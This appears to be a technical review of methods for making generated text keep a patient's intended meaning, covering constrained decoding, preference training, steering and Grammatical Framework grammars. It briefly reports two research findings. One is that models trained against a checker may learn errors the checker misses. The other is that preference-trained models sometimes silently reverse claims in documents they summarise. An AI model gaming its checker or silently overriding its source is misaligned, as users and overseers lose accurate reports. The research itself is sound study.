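| Helper model | Approximately | Training once, then slower writing | Finite automata |
| SHIM | Approximately | A few minutes of fitting for each grammar | Grammars |

A speech device usually needs one sentence at a time, with different required words in each. This makes GUARD and SHIM less suitable, along with adaptive rejection sampling, which is most efficient when it produces many texts under the same rule. A sensible design would prompt the model to use the required words, generate a few drafts and output the first that satisfies the rule. If none does, the device could switch to masking with a deadline and a helper model.

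Exactness matters less to a patient than avoiding choices the model rates as very unlikely. The database test supports this, since two approximate methods scored 56.7 and 56.9 per cent, close to the exact method's 57.8 and well above masking's 52.5.

### Right words, wrong message

Kim and colleagues explain that if one acceptable text is 100 times as likely as another under the original model, it is still 100 times as likely under the target. They count this as an advantage because it preserves the model's knowledge, but it also means that following the target exactly does not correct the model's errors about meaning.

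Suppose the required words are "sedative", "unless" and "sister", in that order. The model writes "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" 60 per cent of the time, "Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" 6 per cent of the time, and otherwise a text that lacks a required word. Under the target distribution, the correct sentence rises to 91 per cent and the reversed one to 9 per cent. Every output now contains the required words in order, but the patient is more likely than before to ask for the drug by mistake.

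Adding more required words does not solve the problem.

| What the output must contain | A text that passes but does not convey the message |
|---|---|
| "sedative", "unless" and "sister", in order | Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees. |
| All ten words of the patient's sentence, in order | Do not wait, give me the sedative unless my sister agrees. |
| The patient's whole sentence, unbroken | Ignore my old note: "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees." |
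| The patient's sentence and nothing else | None |

The second text keeps all ten words in their original order and adds only "wait", yet it is a request for the drug. Banning "wait" would not help, because "delay" or "worry" would have the same effect. The last rule is safe, but it leaves the model nothing to write. All four rules also reject any faithful rephrasing that does not use "unless".

A developer could replace the word test with a program that judges meaning, since rejection sampling and GUARD work with any yes-or-no test. These methods would then guarantee only that every output passes the program. In the story experiment, GUARD guaranteed a joy score above 0.98, which does not guarantee a happy ending. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce undesirable texts when the test doesn't match the real requirement.

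Any constraint on form defines a set of acceptable texts, and it guarantees the message only if every text in the set conveys that message. People can check a small set by reading every text in it. A hospital could approve five ways of saying that the patient refuses the sedative unless the sister agrees, and masking could ensure that the device outputs one of them. If the set is too large to read, the developer needs rules that build each sentence from the message it expresses.

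## Can training or steering make a model keep to the intended meaning?

A mask can force "unless" into a sentence, but it cannot distinguish a sentence that refuses the drug from one that asks for it. Developers can instead train the model to favour faithful text, or steer it by adjusting its calculations as it writes. Neither approach needs an exact test of meaning, but neither guarantees faithful text. Since a language model gives every token some probability, training can make "Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" rare, but not impossible.

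### Learning from invented mistakes

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good examples of a task but not bad ones. Preference training uses pairs of texts, one better and one worse. Writing unfaithful texts by hand to serve as the worse examples is expensive, so SCOPE, a method by Duong and colleagues, generates them automatically.

They first fine-tune a model on half of a dataset. For each input in the other half, they produce a corrupted text with two models. At each token, a program uses the original model with probability α and the fine-tuned model otherwise. The original model sees only the text so far, not the input. If the fine-tuned model has written "Do not give me the sedative", the original might add "before dinner", which is fluent but has no basis in the input. Training then teaches the fine-tuned model to prefer the dataset's own text, y⁺, to the corrupted one, y⁻, by reducing

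loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

P₀ is the probability before preference training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two texts. Doubling the probability of the good text and halving that of the bad one quadruples this ratio. Halving the probability of the good text and cutting that of the bad one to an eighth has the same effect on the loss, but makes the model less likely to write either. When α was low and the two texts were nearly alike, the model did lower the probability of both, and it began to repeat itself. When α was high, the corrupted texts were so easy to recognise that the model learned little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

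Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on four datasets for turning tables or other data into text and three for summarization. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data and with four other methods of reducing unfaithful text. The table shows entailment-based scores out of 100 for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Best of the four other methods | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
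| Describing Wikipedia tables | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| Describing restaurants | 92.6 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Summarising BBC articles | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| Summarising medical papers | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 |

Five people also compared 25 pairs of table descriptions each. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 40 per cent of pairs and the fine-tuned model's in 15 per cent, and found no difference in the rest.

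Some scores fell with SCOPE. With the larger Llama 2 13B, the restaurant score dropped from 93.4 to 91.6. The BBC summaries also shared fewer words with the reference summaries, lowering their ROUGE-L score from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues suggest that SCOPE avoids irrelevant material, but word overlap cannot show whether it also leaves out something useful.

### Learning from missing claims

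For Precise Information Control, the task of expressing a given list of claims and nothing else, He and colleagues built pairs that target both omissions and additions. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on lists of claims paired with closely matching texts. A program then removed random claims from each list, and the fine-tuned model wrote a new text from the remaining claims.

Suppose the list contains the patient's refusal and the sister's power to lift it. Without the second claim, the model writes "Do not give me the sedative." That sentence is an example of an omission when paired with the full list, while the original sentence, with its "unless", is an example of an addition when paired with the shortened list. In each case, the program uses the omission example in training if removing the claims makes the text a much worse answer to the instruction, as estimated from another model's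 probabilities. Otherwise, it uses the addition example.

| Model | Full tasks: average F₁ | Full tasks: flawless outputs | Partial tasks: average precision | Partial tasks: flawless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6 | 36.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.9 | 11.7% | 87.6 | 57.8% |
| After preference training | 91.0 | 28.0% | 93.3 | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 90.5 | 27.9% | 90.2 | 67.7% |

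On the partial tasks, preference training raised average precision but reduced the share of flawless outputs, a drop that a developer tracking only the average would have missed.

The trained model kept its other abilities fairly well. Another model rated its instruction-following 3.92 out of 5, up from 3.75, although it had trouble keeping summaries to 20–25 words. When it used retrieved Wikipedia passages to answer ambiguous questions, it found 61.5 per cent of the correct answers, up from 52.5 per cent.

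These gains are large, but a guarantee would need far more. Among the trained model's biographies, which had about 50 claims each, 8.2 per cent were flawless. Checking each biography takes roughly a hundred judgements, so if errors were independent, that rate would correspond to an error in about 2.5 per cent of judgements. For 99 per cent of biographies to be flawless, errors would have to be about 250 times rarer. This estimate is rough because errors cluster and some are the checker's own.

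### Rewarding what a checker approves

A more recent approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several texts for each prompt and training raises the probability of those that score best. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to mark unsupported passages. A text scores 1 if the checker marks nothing. Otherwise, its score is the negative of the marked share, so a text with a tenth of its length marked scores −0.1. A second reward, for good writing, counts only when the checker marks nothing.

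After training, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers containing unsupported material fell from 3.29 to 1.02 per cent on questions that draw on several documents, and its creative-writing score rose from 17.0 to 27.5 per cent. But the checker that supplied the training reward also measured the drop in unsupported material. On texts labelled by people, it caught 72 per cent of those with unsupported content, but only 61 per cent of the summaries with such content. Training may therefore have taught the model to make errors that the checker misses, and the published rates would not include them. Yu and colleagues say that passing the checker does not guarantee that a text is free of hallucinations.

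*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that when small reasoning models were rewarded only for correct answers, their written reasoning became less faithful to the source, even where the answers were right. Rewarding individual steps helped with questions about a supplied text, but the experiments did not cover long-form writing.

### When training teaches a model to override its source

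Most commercial preference training aims to make models helpful and harmless, which can conflict with faithfulness. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document in each pair agreed with what models have learned, and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 model versions to summarise both, and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary with a separate, open disclaimer still counted as faithful.

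Every model was less faithful to the contradicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety topics its most common failure was to refuse the task, which a reader would notice. Tulu 3 70B often made a worse error, silently reversing the claim. It did this in 6.2 per cent of the contradicting documents on safety topics before preference training and in 46.9 per cent afterwards.

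Changing the pairs helped here too. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training in a smaller model with faithful summaries of contradicting documents as the preferred texts, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Simply telling models to be faithful helped most of them but made five out of 15 worse. One reason was that the instruction banned added opinions, including the disclaimers that had let Gemma 3 12B report a claim while openly disagreeing with it.

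The documents presented false claims as the findings of large studies, so the results may exaggerate the problem. On real posts containing health misinformation, models softened many claims but reversed only two in 4,592 responses. Still, if a patient says that a safe drug makes them ill, the device needs to pass this on unchanged. Developers should test such messages separately, because a model can do well on ordinary messages and still fail on these.

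### Control codes and attribute predictors

An older form of control labels each training example. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) trained a model on conversations about Wikipedia passages. Only 23 per cent of the replies followed from the passage, since people also chatted and gave opinions. A program put control codes in front of each input to mark whether the reply followed from the passage, used mostly the passage's words and avoided the first person. After training, the model always received the codes for faithful replies.

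With the codes, the share of replies from the model T5 that followed from the passage rose from 45 to 89 per cent. Allowing up to ten attempts at a reply raised it to 94 per cent. The same entailment model assigned the training labels and scored the results.

Attribute predictors work during decoding and leave the model itself unchanged. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) train a small program to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one will have an attribute *a*, such as formality. If u is the text so far and v a possible next token, then

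P(v | u, a) ∝ P(v | u) × P(a | uv)

FUDGE multiplies the model's own probability for each token by a learned estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. The same correction, with the exact probability in place of the estimate, would make constrained decoding follow its target distribution. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE cannot fully guarantee the attribute, because the estimate can be wrong and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

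In tests on translating casual Spanish conversation into formal English, FUDGE raised the formality score only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the output matched the reference translations as well as before, with a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap) of about 22. Translating first and then rewriting in a formal style raised formality to 0.97, but the BLEU score fell to 9.6 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

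### Imagining a listener

*RSA-Control* replaces the trained predictor with an imagined listener. For every possible next token, the method estimates how confidently a listener would infer the intended attribute from the text so far. It needs no extra training, because a language model plays the listener. The model runs with one prompt that describes the target attribute and others that describe alternatives. If S(v | a) is the probability of token v under the prompt for attribute a, the listener's belief is

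L(a | uv) = S(v | a) × L(a | u) / Σ S(v | a′) × L(a′ | u)

where the sum covers all the attributes. The system then chooses the next token in proportion to

P(v | input, u) × L(a | uv)^α

where α sets the strength of control.

Suppose the device has written "Do not give me the sedative" and the model wrongly ranks "if" above "unless" as the next word. The target prompt describes a patient whose sister can permit the drug, and the alternative describes a patient whose sister can forbid it. So far, the listener considers the two prompts equally likely. The probabilities in this example are invented.

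| Next token | Model alone | Under the target prompt | Under the alternative | Listener's belief in the target | Result with α = 1 | Result with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unless" | 40% | 60% | 15% | 80% | 68% | 97.6% |
| "if" | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Full stop | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 11% | 2.3% |

For "unless", the listener's belief is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. With α = 1, the product is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and dividing by the sum of all three products, 0.47, gives "unless" a probability of 68 per cent. Stronger control almost eliminates "if". The full stop, which drops the exception, still appears more often than "if" because it gives the listener no evidence for either meaning.

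The example works only if the developer already knows which reading is right and can describe it in a prompt. The listener must also understand "unless", which is doubtful if it is the same model that writes the text and misuses the word.

The published experiments controlled style, and the listener's prompts deliberately left out the input. When the researchers added the input, a news article, to these prompts, the method had difficulty controlling readability any better than an ordinary instruction did. But without the input, the listener cannot detect that a claim has changed. Controlling meaning may therefore require including the input, even though this worked poorly for style.

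The method also adjusts α at each token:

α = α₀ + (r_c / r_a) × α₁

Here r_c falls as control pushes the text away from what the input makes likely, and r_a grows as the listener recognises the attribute more easily. With α₀ and α₁ both at 10, r_c at 0.8 and r_a at 2, α would be 14. Control therefore weakens when it is already working or is distorting the text too much.

With GPT-2, a model from 2019, the method cut the average rate across six kinds of toxic content from 22.2 to 8.8 per cent at the stronger of two settings. At the milder setting, people rated the texts as fluent as before, but their coherence score fell from 4.73 to 4.40 out of 5. With Llama 2, the method made news summaries slightly easier to read than an instruction alone did, and people rated them equally faithful. But the summaries shared fewer words with the reference summaries, and generation was 18 per cent slower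 and used 23 per cent more memory.

### Turning an instruction up or down

A recent related method lets the speaker set how strongly a phrase affects the text. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each token's probability with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", then multiply the difference in log-probability by a number the speaker sets with a slider. If the phrase doubles a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, a setting of 2 doubles it again to 0.4, before the system rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

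In tests with Qwen3-8B, moving the slider up one step raised the perceived strength by 0.61 steps on average, compared with 0.32 when the prompt gave the desired strength as a number. Twelve people then used the sliders to reproduce texts with four specified features. They achieved an average of 3.61 features, compared with 3.31 by prompting alone.

Zhang and colleagues leave requirements with distinct values, such as the number of paragraphs, to the prompt. The condition the patient sets is also of this kind. A refusal can be more or less polite, but there is no useful setting halfway between "if my sister agrees" and "unless my sister agrees".

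Context-aware decoding, one of the methods Duong and colleagues compared with SCOPE, amplifies the effect of the whole input in a similar way. It raised Llama 2 7B's score on medical summaries from 46.9 to 52.7 but made no real difference to its descriptions of Wikipedia tables.

### Steering inside the network

In each of its layers, a language model recalculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) presents a steering method called LiSeCo, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

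The developer first trains a linear probe for each layer. This is a simple classifier that estimates from the activations x whether the text is of an unwanted kind:

P(unwanted | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

with w pointing towards unwanted text. Writing v = −w for the opposite direction, the allowed region contains every x for which this estimate is at most a chosen limit p, which means

v·x ≥ ln(1/p − 1)

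The boundary of this region is flat, like a line across a page. If x is already inside, LiSeCo leaves it alone. If not, it adds the smallest correction that reaches the boundary:

θ = [(ln(1/p − 1) − v·x) / ‖v‖²] × v

Moving parallel to the boundary would not change the estimate, so the shortest route goes straight towards it, in the direction of v.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v = (3, 4) and x = (0.2, −0.4). Then v·x = −1, and the probe's estimated probability of unwanted text is 73 per cent. To meet a limit of 10 per cent, v·x must rise to ln 9, or about 2.20. The correction is (3.20 / 25) × (3, 4), or about (0.38, 0.51). Adding it moves x to about (0.58, 0.11) and lowers the estimate to 10 per cent.

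LiSeCo repeats this in every layer for each new token, so the probe's estimate never exceeds p. This guarantee in probability applies to the estimate. It extends to the text only if a flat boundary separates wanted from unwanted meanings and the probe has found that boundary.

Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption on toxicity. Their probes, trained on 30,000 labelled comments, classified 86 to 90 per cent of new comments correctly. They then used LiSeCo to steer Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and scored the generated texts for toxicity with a separate classifier. Lower limits produced fewer toxic texts, but the toxic share stayed within the guaranteed limit only for Mistral. The probes' scores correlated weakly with the classifier's, at 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia. The texts stayed fairly natural, though stricter limits tended to make them less natural,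 and generation took 8 to 17 per cent longer.

Toxicity is an easier target than a patient's message, because the same probe can be used for every text. To preserve the sister's role, a developer would need a probe that separates "her agreement permits the drug" from "her agreement forbids it", and other messages would need other probes. A probe that is right nine times in ten would be too unreliable for a message about a sedative, even if the system enforced the probe's estimate exactly.

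Steering a model towards faithfulness in general may be easier than steering it towards a particular message. In Gemma 3 27B, Zahraei and colleagues found that the difference between contradicting and agreeing documents lay almost entirely along one direction in the activations. In a test with 30 documents on safety topics, removing the component along that direction corrected 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries. Steering along the direction raised faithfulness from 76 to 93 per cent. These interventions could make a model less likely to override a speaker, but they would not help if the model had misread the keywords.

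Other recent work tries to improve steering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the kind of controller that engineers use to keep machines stable, and offers robustness guarantees. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev and Pham (2026) adapt the correction to each set of activations instead of assuming that one fixed direction suits every text. Both papers evaluate their methods on attributes such as style and on how readily a model produces harmful content, but not on whether the text keeps a specific intended message.

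Steering also complicates testing. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under its mathematical assumptions, that steering almost always puts a model into internal states that no prompt could produce. A hospital that tested its device without steering would therefore need to test it again with steering on.

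## Can a grammar guarantee meaning as well as form?

Rule-based systems use explicit rules to turn a meaning representation, such as a tree or a logical formula, into a sentence. Every word therefore comes from either the representation or a rule.

The simplest rules are templates with slots, but they easily produce ungrammatical sentences. The patient's template, "Do not give me {drug} unless {person} agrees", fails when the person is "my parents", because the verb should then be "agree". Ranta (2022) points out in *Multilingual Text Generation for Abstract Wikipedia in Grammatical Framework* that "You have {X} new messages" is ungrammatical when X is 1. German needs at least three templates for "X was born in Y", because the word order changes after "according to Z" and again after "Z believes that".

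Grammatical Framework (GF), the programming language that Ranta uses, handles such details with proper grammar rules. A GF grammar has an abstract syntax, which defines the messages it can express, and a concrete syntax for each language, which contains the rules for writing those messages out.

### A small grammar for the patient's sentence

The abstract syntax consists of functions, each of which builds one kind of unit from others. Six functions are enough for the patient's message.

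| Function | What it builds | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sedative | a Drug | "the sedative" |
| Sister | a Person | "my sister" |
| Give (Drug) | an Action | "give me" + drug |
| Refuse (Action) | a Request | "do not" + action |
| Agree (Person) | a Condition | person + "agrees" |
| Unless (Request, Condition) | a Message | request + "unless" + condition |

In GF's own notation, the last row takes two lines, one for the abstract syntax and one for the English rule, with ++ joining the pieces:

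fun Unless : Request -> Condition -> Message

lin Unless r c = r ++ "unless" ++ c

The patient's message is the tree

Unless (Refuse (Give Sedative)) (Agree Sister)

and the program works from the innermost parts outwards:

1. Give Sedative → "give me the sedative"
2. Refuse (Give Sedative) → "do not give me the sedative"
3. Agree Sister → "my sister agrees"
4. The whole tree → "do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees"

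The rules for Sedative, Give and Agree determine the choice of words. The rule for Refuse puts "do not" in front of the action, and no function negates a condition, so "not" can't appear in the clause about the sister. Only one rule produces "unless", and someone would have to build a different tree or change that rule to get "if" instead.

The same tree can be translated into logic. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses GF in this way, with further definitions that interpret each tree as a formula. If Refuse means "not", and Unless means that the request holds whenever the condition does not, the patient's tree becomes

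not agree(sister) → not give(nurse, sedative, patient)

To add "my parents", the programmer stores a grammatical number, singular or plural, with each person, and the rule for Agree uses it to choose between "agrees" and "agree". A German version keeps the tree and replaces only the rules in the right-hand column. Its rule for Refuse puts "nicht" after the drug. Its rule for Agree supplies two word orders, "meine Schwester stimmt zu" for a main clause and "meine Schwester zustimmt" for a subordinate one, and the rule for Unless picks the second:

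Geben Sie mir das Beruhigungsmittel nicht, außer wenn meine Schwester zustimmt.

Programmers rarely have to write such rules from scratch, because GF's Resource Grammar Library supplies word forms, agreement and word order. By 2022 it was complete for about 40 languages.

### What the grammar guarantees

Write L(t) for the text that the grammar produces from a tree t. In GF, the text for a function f applied to some parts depends only on f's own rule, f*, and on what the grammar has produced for the parts:

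L(f t₁ … tₙ) = f*(L(t₁), …, L(tₙ))

Call a rule correct if its result expresses the right meaning whenever its parts do. Rules for single words have no parts, so a person can check them directly. If all the rules are correct, so is every phrase built from those words, every larger phrase built from those phrases, and eventually the whole sentence. The guarantee is therefore:

If the tree represents the speaker's message and every rule is correct, the sentence expresses that message.

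This proof covers every output, including messages that nobody has tested. With 50 drugs and 20 people, the patient's grammar would have 74 rules and could produce 1,000 conditional refusals. Checking the 74 rules shows that each of the 1,000 sentences can be read as intended, but does not yet rule out other readings.

Both conditions can fail. The tree may be wrong, for example because the patient entered only three keywords, or a rule may be wrong. GF's type checker rejects a rule that puts a person where a drug belongs, but it accepts one that writes "if" for Unless. That error would reverse every conditional refusal the device speaks. A tester would probably notice it sooner than a language model's occasional slip, but until then it would affect every patient.

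No program can certify the English rules, because English has no formal definition to compare them with. Ranta (2026) makes this point in *Symbolic Informalization* about Informath, a GF-based system that translates formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. Informath takes statements of the kind that proof checkers such as Lean can verify, typically producing sentences such as "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

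Ranta divides the preservation of meaning into two requirements. Semantic completeness means that every formal statement has a translation with the same meaning. Semantic soundness means that everything the grammar can express translates back into the formal language without loss. The current system is not fully sound, because translating back can fail, or can give several results when a word has more than one formal meaning.

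Informath also rewords its sentences to make them read better. If t is a basic tree, its rewordings must satisfy

rewordings(t) ⊆ {t′ : meaning(t′) = t}

so the system may use a new tree t′ only if its meaning rules turn t′ back into t. For the patient, "I refuse the sedative unless my sister consents" would qualify. The inclusion is deliberately one-way, because Ranta found that some rewordings with the right meaning were misleading or clumsy. Users can add their own rewording rules, which the system expects to preserve meaning but does not derive from the meaning rules. A program could test each rewording by converting it back.

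### Checking a sentence by parsing it

GF grammars are reversible, so the rules that write sentences can also parse them. A device can therefore turn its finished sentence back into trees before speaking:

t → L(t) → all trees that the sentence could come from

The sentence has one reading in this grammar if the parser returns only t, and is ambiguous if it returns other trees as well. This parser lists every tree that the rules allow, whereas the statistical parsers used to score generated text have to estimate which tree is right.

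The check can miss mistakes because generation and parsing use the same rules. Suppose a programmer has typed "if" in the rule for Unless. The device says "Do not give me the sedative if my sister agrees," the parser turns "if" back into Unless, and the check passes. A richer grammar detects some of these mistakes. If it also contains a correct rule for If, the sentence parses into two trees and the device can raise an alarm.

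### Sentences with two readings

Suppose the patient wants to refuse the sedative and have the nurse call the sister. A grammar that can join requests with "and" might produce "Do not give me the sedative and call my sister." If it can also join actions, the sentence has two parses:

- (do not give me the sedative) and (call my sister)
- do not (give me the sedative and call my sister)

The round trip recovers the intended tree, so the sentence passes a test that checks only whether that tree is among the results. But a nurse who applies "do not" to both actions will not call the sister. The device needs to accept a wording only if the intended tree is the sole result, and otherwise choose another, such as "Call my sister and do not give me the sedative."

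A program can sometimes rule out the extra parse. In Ranta's example "for all numbers x, x is even or x is odd", one parse leaves the second x undefined, so a type checker discards it. Both readings of the patient's sentence make sense, so type checking would not help.

Readers also disagree about what some sentences mean. Ranta asked people about "every number is not even". Some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that none are. "Every nurse does not know about my allergy" is ambiguous in the same way, and a patient's safety could depend on which reading a doctor chooses. Informath avoids producing such sentences and writes "it is not the case that every number is even" for the first meaning. When it parses other people's text, it accepts the ambiguous form and returns both readings.

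Parsing cannot reveal an ambiguity that the grammar's trees do not represent. "My sister agrees" could mean that she agrees to the drug or that she agrees with the refusal, but both meanings have the same tree, Agree Sister. To remove the ambiguity, the programmer has to give Agree a second part for what she agrees to, so that the device can say "unless my sister agrees that I should have it". If the patient has two sisters, the tree also needs the sister's name. A single parse therefore shows that a sentence is unambiguous within the grammar, but a listener may still find another meaning.

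### Controlled natural languages

A controlled natural language is a subset of a language such as English, with vocabulary and syntax restricted so that a program can interpret every sentence. The speaker can write the message in words instead of building a tree. ForTheL and Naproche are controlled languages for mathematics, and according to Ranta, mathematicians have used Naproche for advanced work as well as teaching. *A CNL for Contract-Oriented Diagrams* (2014) uses GF to translate between controlled English and a formal model of a contract. *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) describes a wiki that uses the same technique to translate entries between languages.

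Many controlled languages remove ambiguity by rule. A designer might decide that "and" binds more tightly than "or", so that "Call my sister and my doctor or the night nurse" means calling either both the sister and the doctor or only the night nurse. The program then has only one reading, but a nurse who doesn't know the rule may call the sister and then choose between the doctor and the night nurse.

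Ranta therefore prefers wording that readers can understand without learning a rule. "Call either my sister and my doctor or the night nurse" has the first meaning, and "Call my sister and either my doctor or the night nurse" has the second. "Either" marks where the choice begins, like an opening bracket. A hospital could teach its staff the rules of a controlled language, but it can't expect visitors to know them.

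### Abstract Wikipedia in 2026

Abstract Wikipedia is a Wikimedia Foundation project to store article content once, in a language-independent form, and generate text from it in many languages. Ranta (2022) tested GF for this purpose, but the Foundation built its own system. The project relies on Wikifunctions, a library of functions that volunteers write, to turn structured data into sentences, according to the Wikipedia newspaper The Signpost (2026).

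Ranta lists consistency as an advantage of the approach, because every language version can have the same content, whereas versions now differ and even contradict each other. But the guarantee covers only what the program does. One of Ranta's example trees gives the population of the United States as 331449281, while the sentence printed for it has 33144928, about a tenth as many. A rule that copies a number cannot drop a digit, so the digit was probably lost when the paper was prepared. Even with faithful generation, an error in the database would appear in every language.

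The project opened for public preview in March 2026 and reached 200 content pages on 27 March (Wikimedia, 2026). In July, contributors to Wikifunctions' *Project chat* (2026) were still arguing about its prospects. One noted that the Foundation had approved the project in 2020 and expected the first articles in 2023. Another wrote that few functions worked yet for languages other than English. A third reported almost never seeing an article fully available in French, and usually not in German either.

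Contributors also discussed the repetition of words in every sentence. One replied that active volunteers gave this a low priority because fixing it would mean rewriting sentences with pronouns or merging them into lists. Integration into the ordinary Wikipedias was planned for the first quarter of the Foundation's current annual plan. These are discussion-page comments, not measurements, but they suggest that the main difficulty is covering enough subjects and languages in readable prose.

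### Combining a grammar with a language model

Language models can supply some of the range and fluency that grammars lack. Whether the guarantee survives depends on what the model does.

| The model's job | Step without a guarantee | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the input into a tree, for the grammar to write out | Input → tree | The speaker reads and confirms the sentence |
| Rewrite the grammar's sentence | Sentence → new sentence | Reject any rewrite that does not parse back to the same tree alone |
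| Write the sentence directly from a tree or graph | Tree → sentence | Checks that can make mistakes |
| Choose among the grammar's sentences | None, if every candidate is faithful and unambiguous | None needed |
| Write new grammar rules | The new rules | A person checks each rule before use |

Ranta describes an arrangement for mathematics in which a user poses a problem in ordinary language, a model translates it into formal code and finds a proof, and a proof checker verifies the proof. The model may still have proved a different theorem from the one the user meant. Informath translates the formal theorem back into ordinary language, so the user can spot any difference without reading code.

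A speech device could do the same with "sedative", "sister" and "not". The model proposes several trees, the grammar writes a sentence for each, and the patient picks one. Each sentence expresses its tree, so the patient can check the tree by reading the sentence. The device can also compare the trees and drop duplicates. Masking, as in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), can ensure that the model writes a well-formed tree, but it can't ensure that the tree is the right one, so the patient still has to notice if every suggestion is wrong.

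**Rewriting for fluency.** The grammar produces a faithful sentence, but a model then rewrites it and may change its meaning. The task resembles the full version of Precise Information Control, where GPT-4o usually added or left out at least one claim, although the lists of claims there were much longer than a patient's message. Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against such additions in March 2026. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) explains that editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if a person reviews them and the model adds no content of its own.

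Parsing the rewrite with the original grammar would restore the guarantee but remove most of the benefit of rewriting. If the grammar can parse the new sentence, a developer could usually have made the grammar generate it in the first place. If it can't, the device has to reject the sentence, however good it is.

**Writing from a graph.** Some systems keep the formal message but let a model write all the text. The Columbia thesis *Structured representations as a lens for meaning* uses graphs of concepts as plans for a language model, and reports more controllable text than earlier methods produced, but no guarantee of its meaning. Gardent's *Semantically Consistent LLM-Based Text Generation (SemLLM)* compares three ways of turning data into text in nine languages, including Breton, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Prompting a language model worked better than training translation models on the task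 or generating English text and then machine-translating it.

On unfamiliar kinds of data, prompting gained most in the four languages with the fewest resources. This is an advantage over grammars, since only one of the four, Maltese, appears in Ranta's 2022 list of Wikipedia languages that GF's library covers. But Gardent also uses a patient record to illustrate what can go wrong. One faulty text describes a 45-year-old man with pneumonia as a 21-year-old woman with a migraine, and another leaves out the treatment.

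Informath often produces thousands of wordings for a single statement and ranks them by a penalty. The penalty combines features such as length, complexity and the number of alternative parses, and users can set the weight of each. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking instead. The model could not add false content, because it would only choose among sentences that the rules have already produced.

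A generator that ranks sentences by score can still choose an ambiguous one, even if the score penalizes ambiguity. Suppose each word adds one point, each extra parse adds half a point, and the lowest score wins. "Do not give me the sedative and call my sister" has ten words and one extra parse, so it scores 10.5. It beats "Do not give me the sedative, and do call my sister", which has eleven words and no extra parse and scores 11. A device that speaks for patients should remove ambiguous sentences before ranking the rest.

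Informath's grammars for Czech, Finnish and Polish were developed with Anthropic's model Claude. They compile, but nobody had checked them at the time of Ranta's paper. Compiling shows that a grammar's parts fit together, but it would not catch a wrong Finnish word for "unless". Ranta also reports early experiments in which a model writes the table that links formal symbols to words, and says that someone must check the table independently.

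The main attraction of this arrangement is that the check is finite. If a model writes 500 rules for a speech device, a person has to review only those 500. A user who sends a hundred messages a day produces 36,500 a year, and without a grammar each of them could contain a new error. Once the rules are right, the device no longer uses the model, so updating the model can't change what the device says.

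### Coverage, style and labour

In a 2024 paper, Jiang, Li and Jamnik criticized rule-based translation from formal mathematics as rigid, hard to build and difficult to extend to new formal languages. Ranta, who quotes these objections, designed Informath partly to answer them.

Labour is the objection that recent work answers best. Informath has about 200 grammar rules, which expand into 87,000 rules in a simpler notation without GF's shortcuts. Someone who needs a new term can usually add a single line, such as

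Div : "#1 divides #2" | "#2 is divisible by #1"

which gives two wordings for one formal symbol. The main dictionary holds about 4,000 words, almost all with English forms but fewer in the other languages. These figures measure size. Ranta gives no error rate for the sentences and no test of how well readers understand them.

The guarantee also doesn't cover all of the work. In a case study on a textbook of advanced mathematics, automatic conversion from the proof language Agda produced such bloated code that the researcher converted it by hand. Anyone who converts by hand has to check the conversion as well as the grammar.

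Stiff prose is harder to fix, because making sentences smoother can introduce new misreadings. One common fix is to merge sentences that share material. Suppose the patient also refuses a sleeping pill on the same condition. A careless rule would join the two drugs with "and", producing "Do not give me the sedative and the sleeping pill unless my sister agrees." A nurse could take this as a ban on giving both together and bring one of them. The rule has to use "or" after a negation. Each such improvement has to be checked separately, but once it is correct it doesn't need to be checked again.

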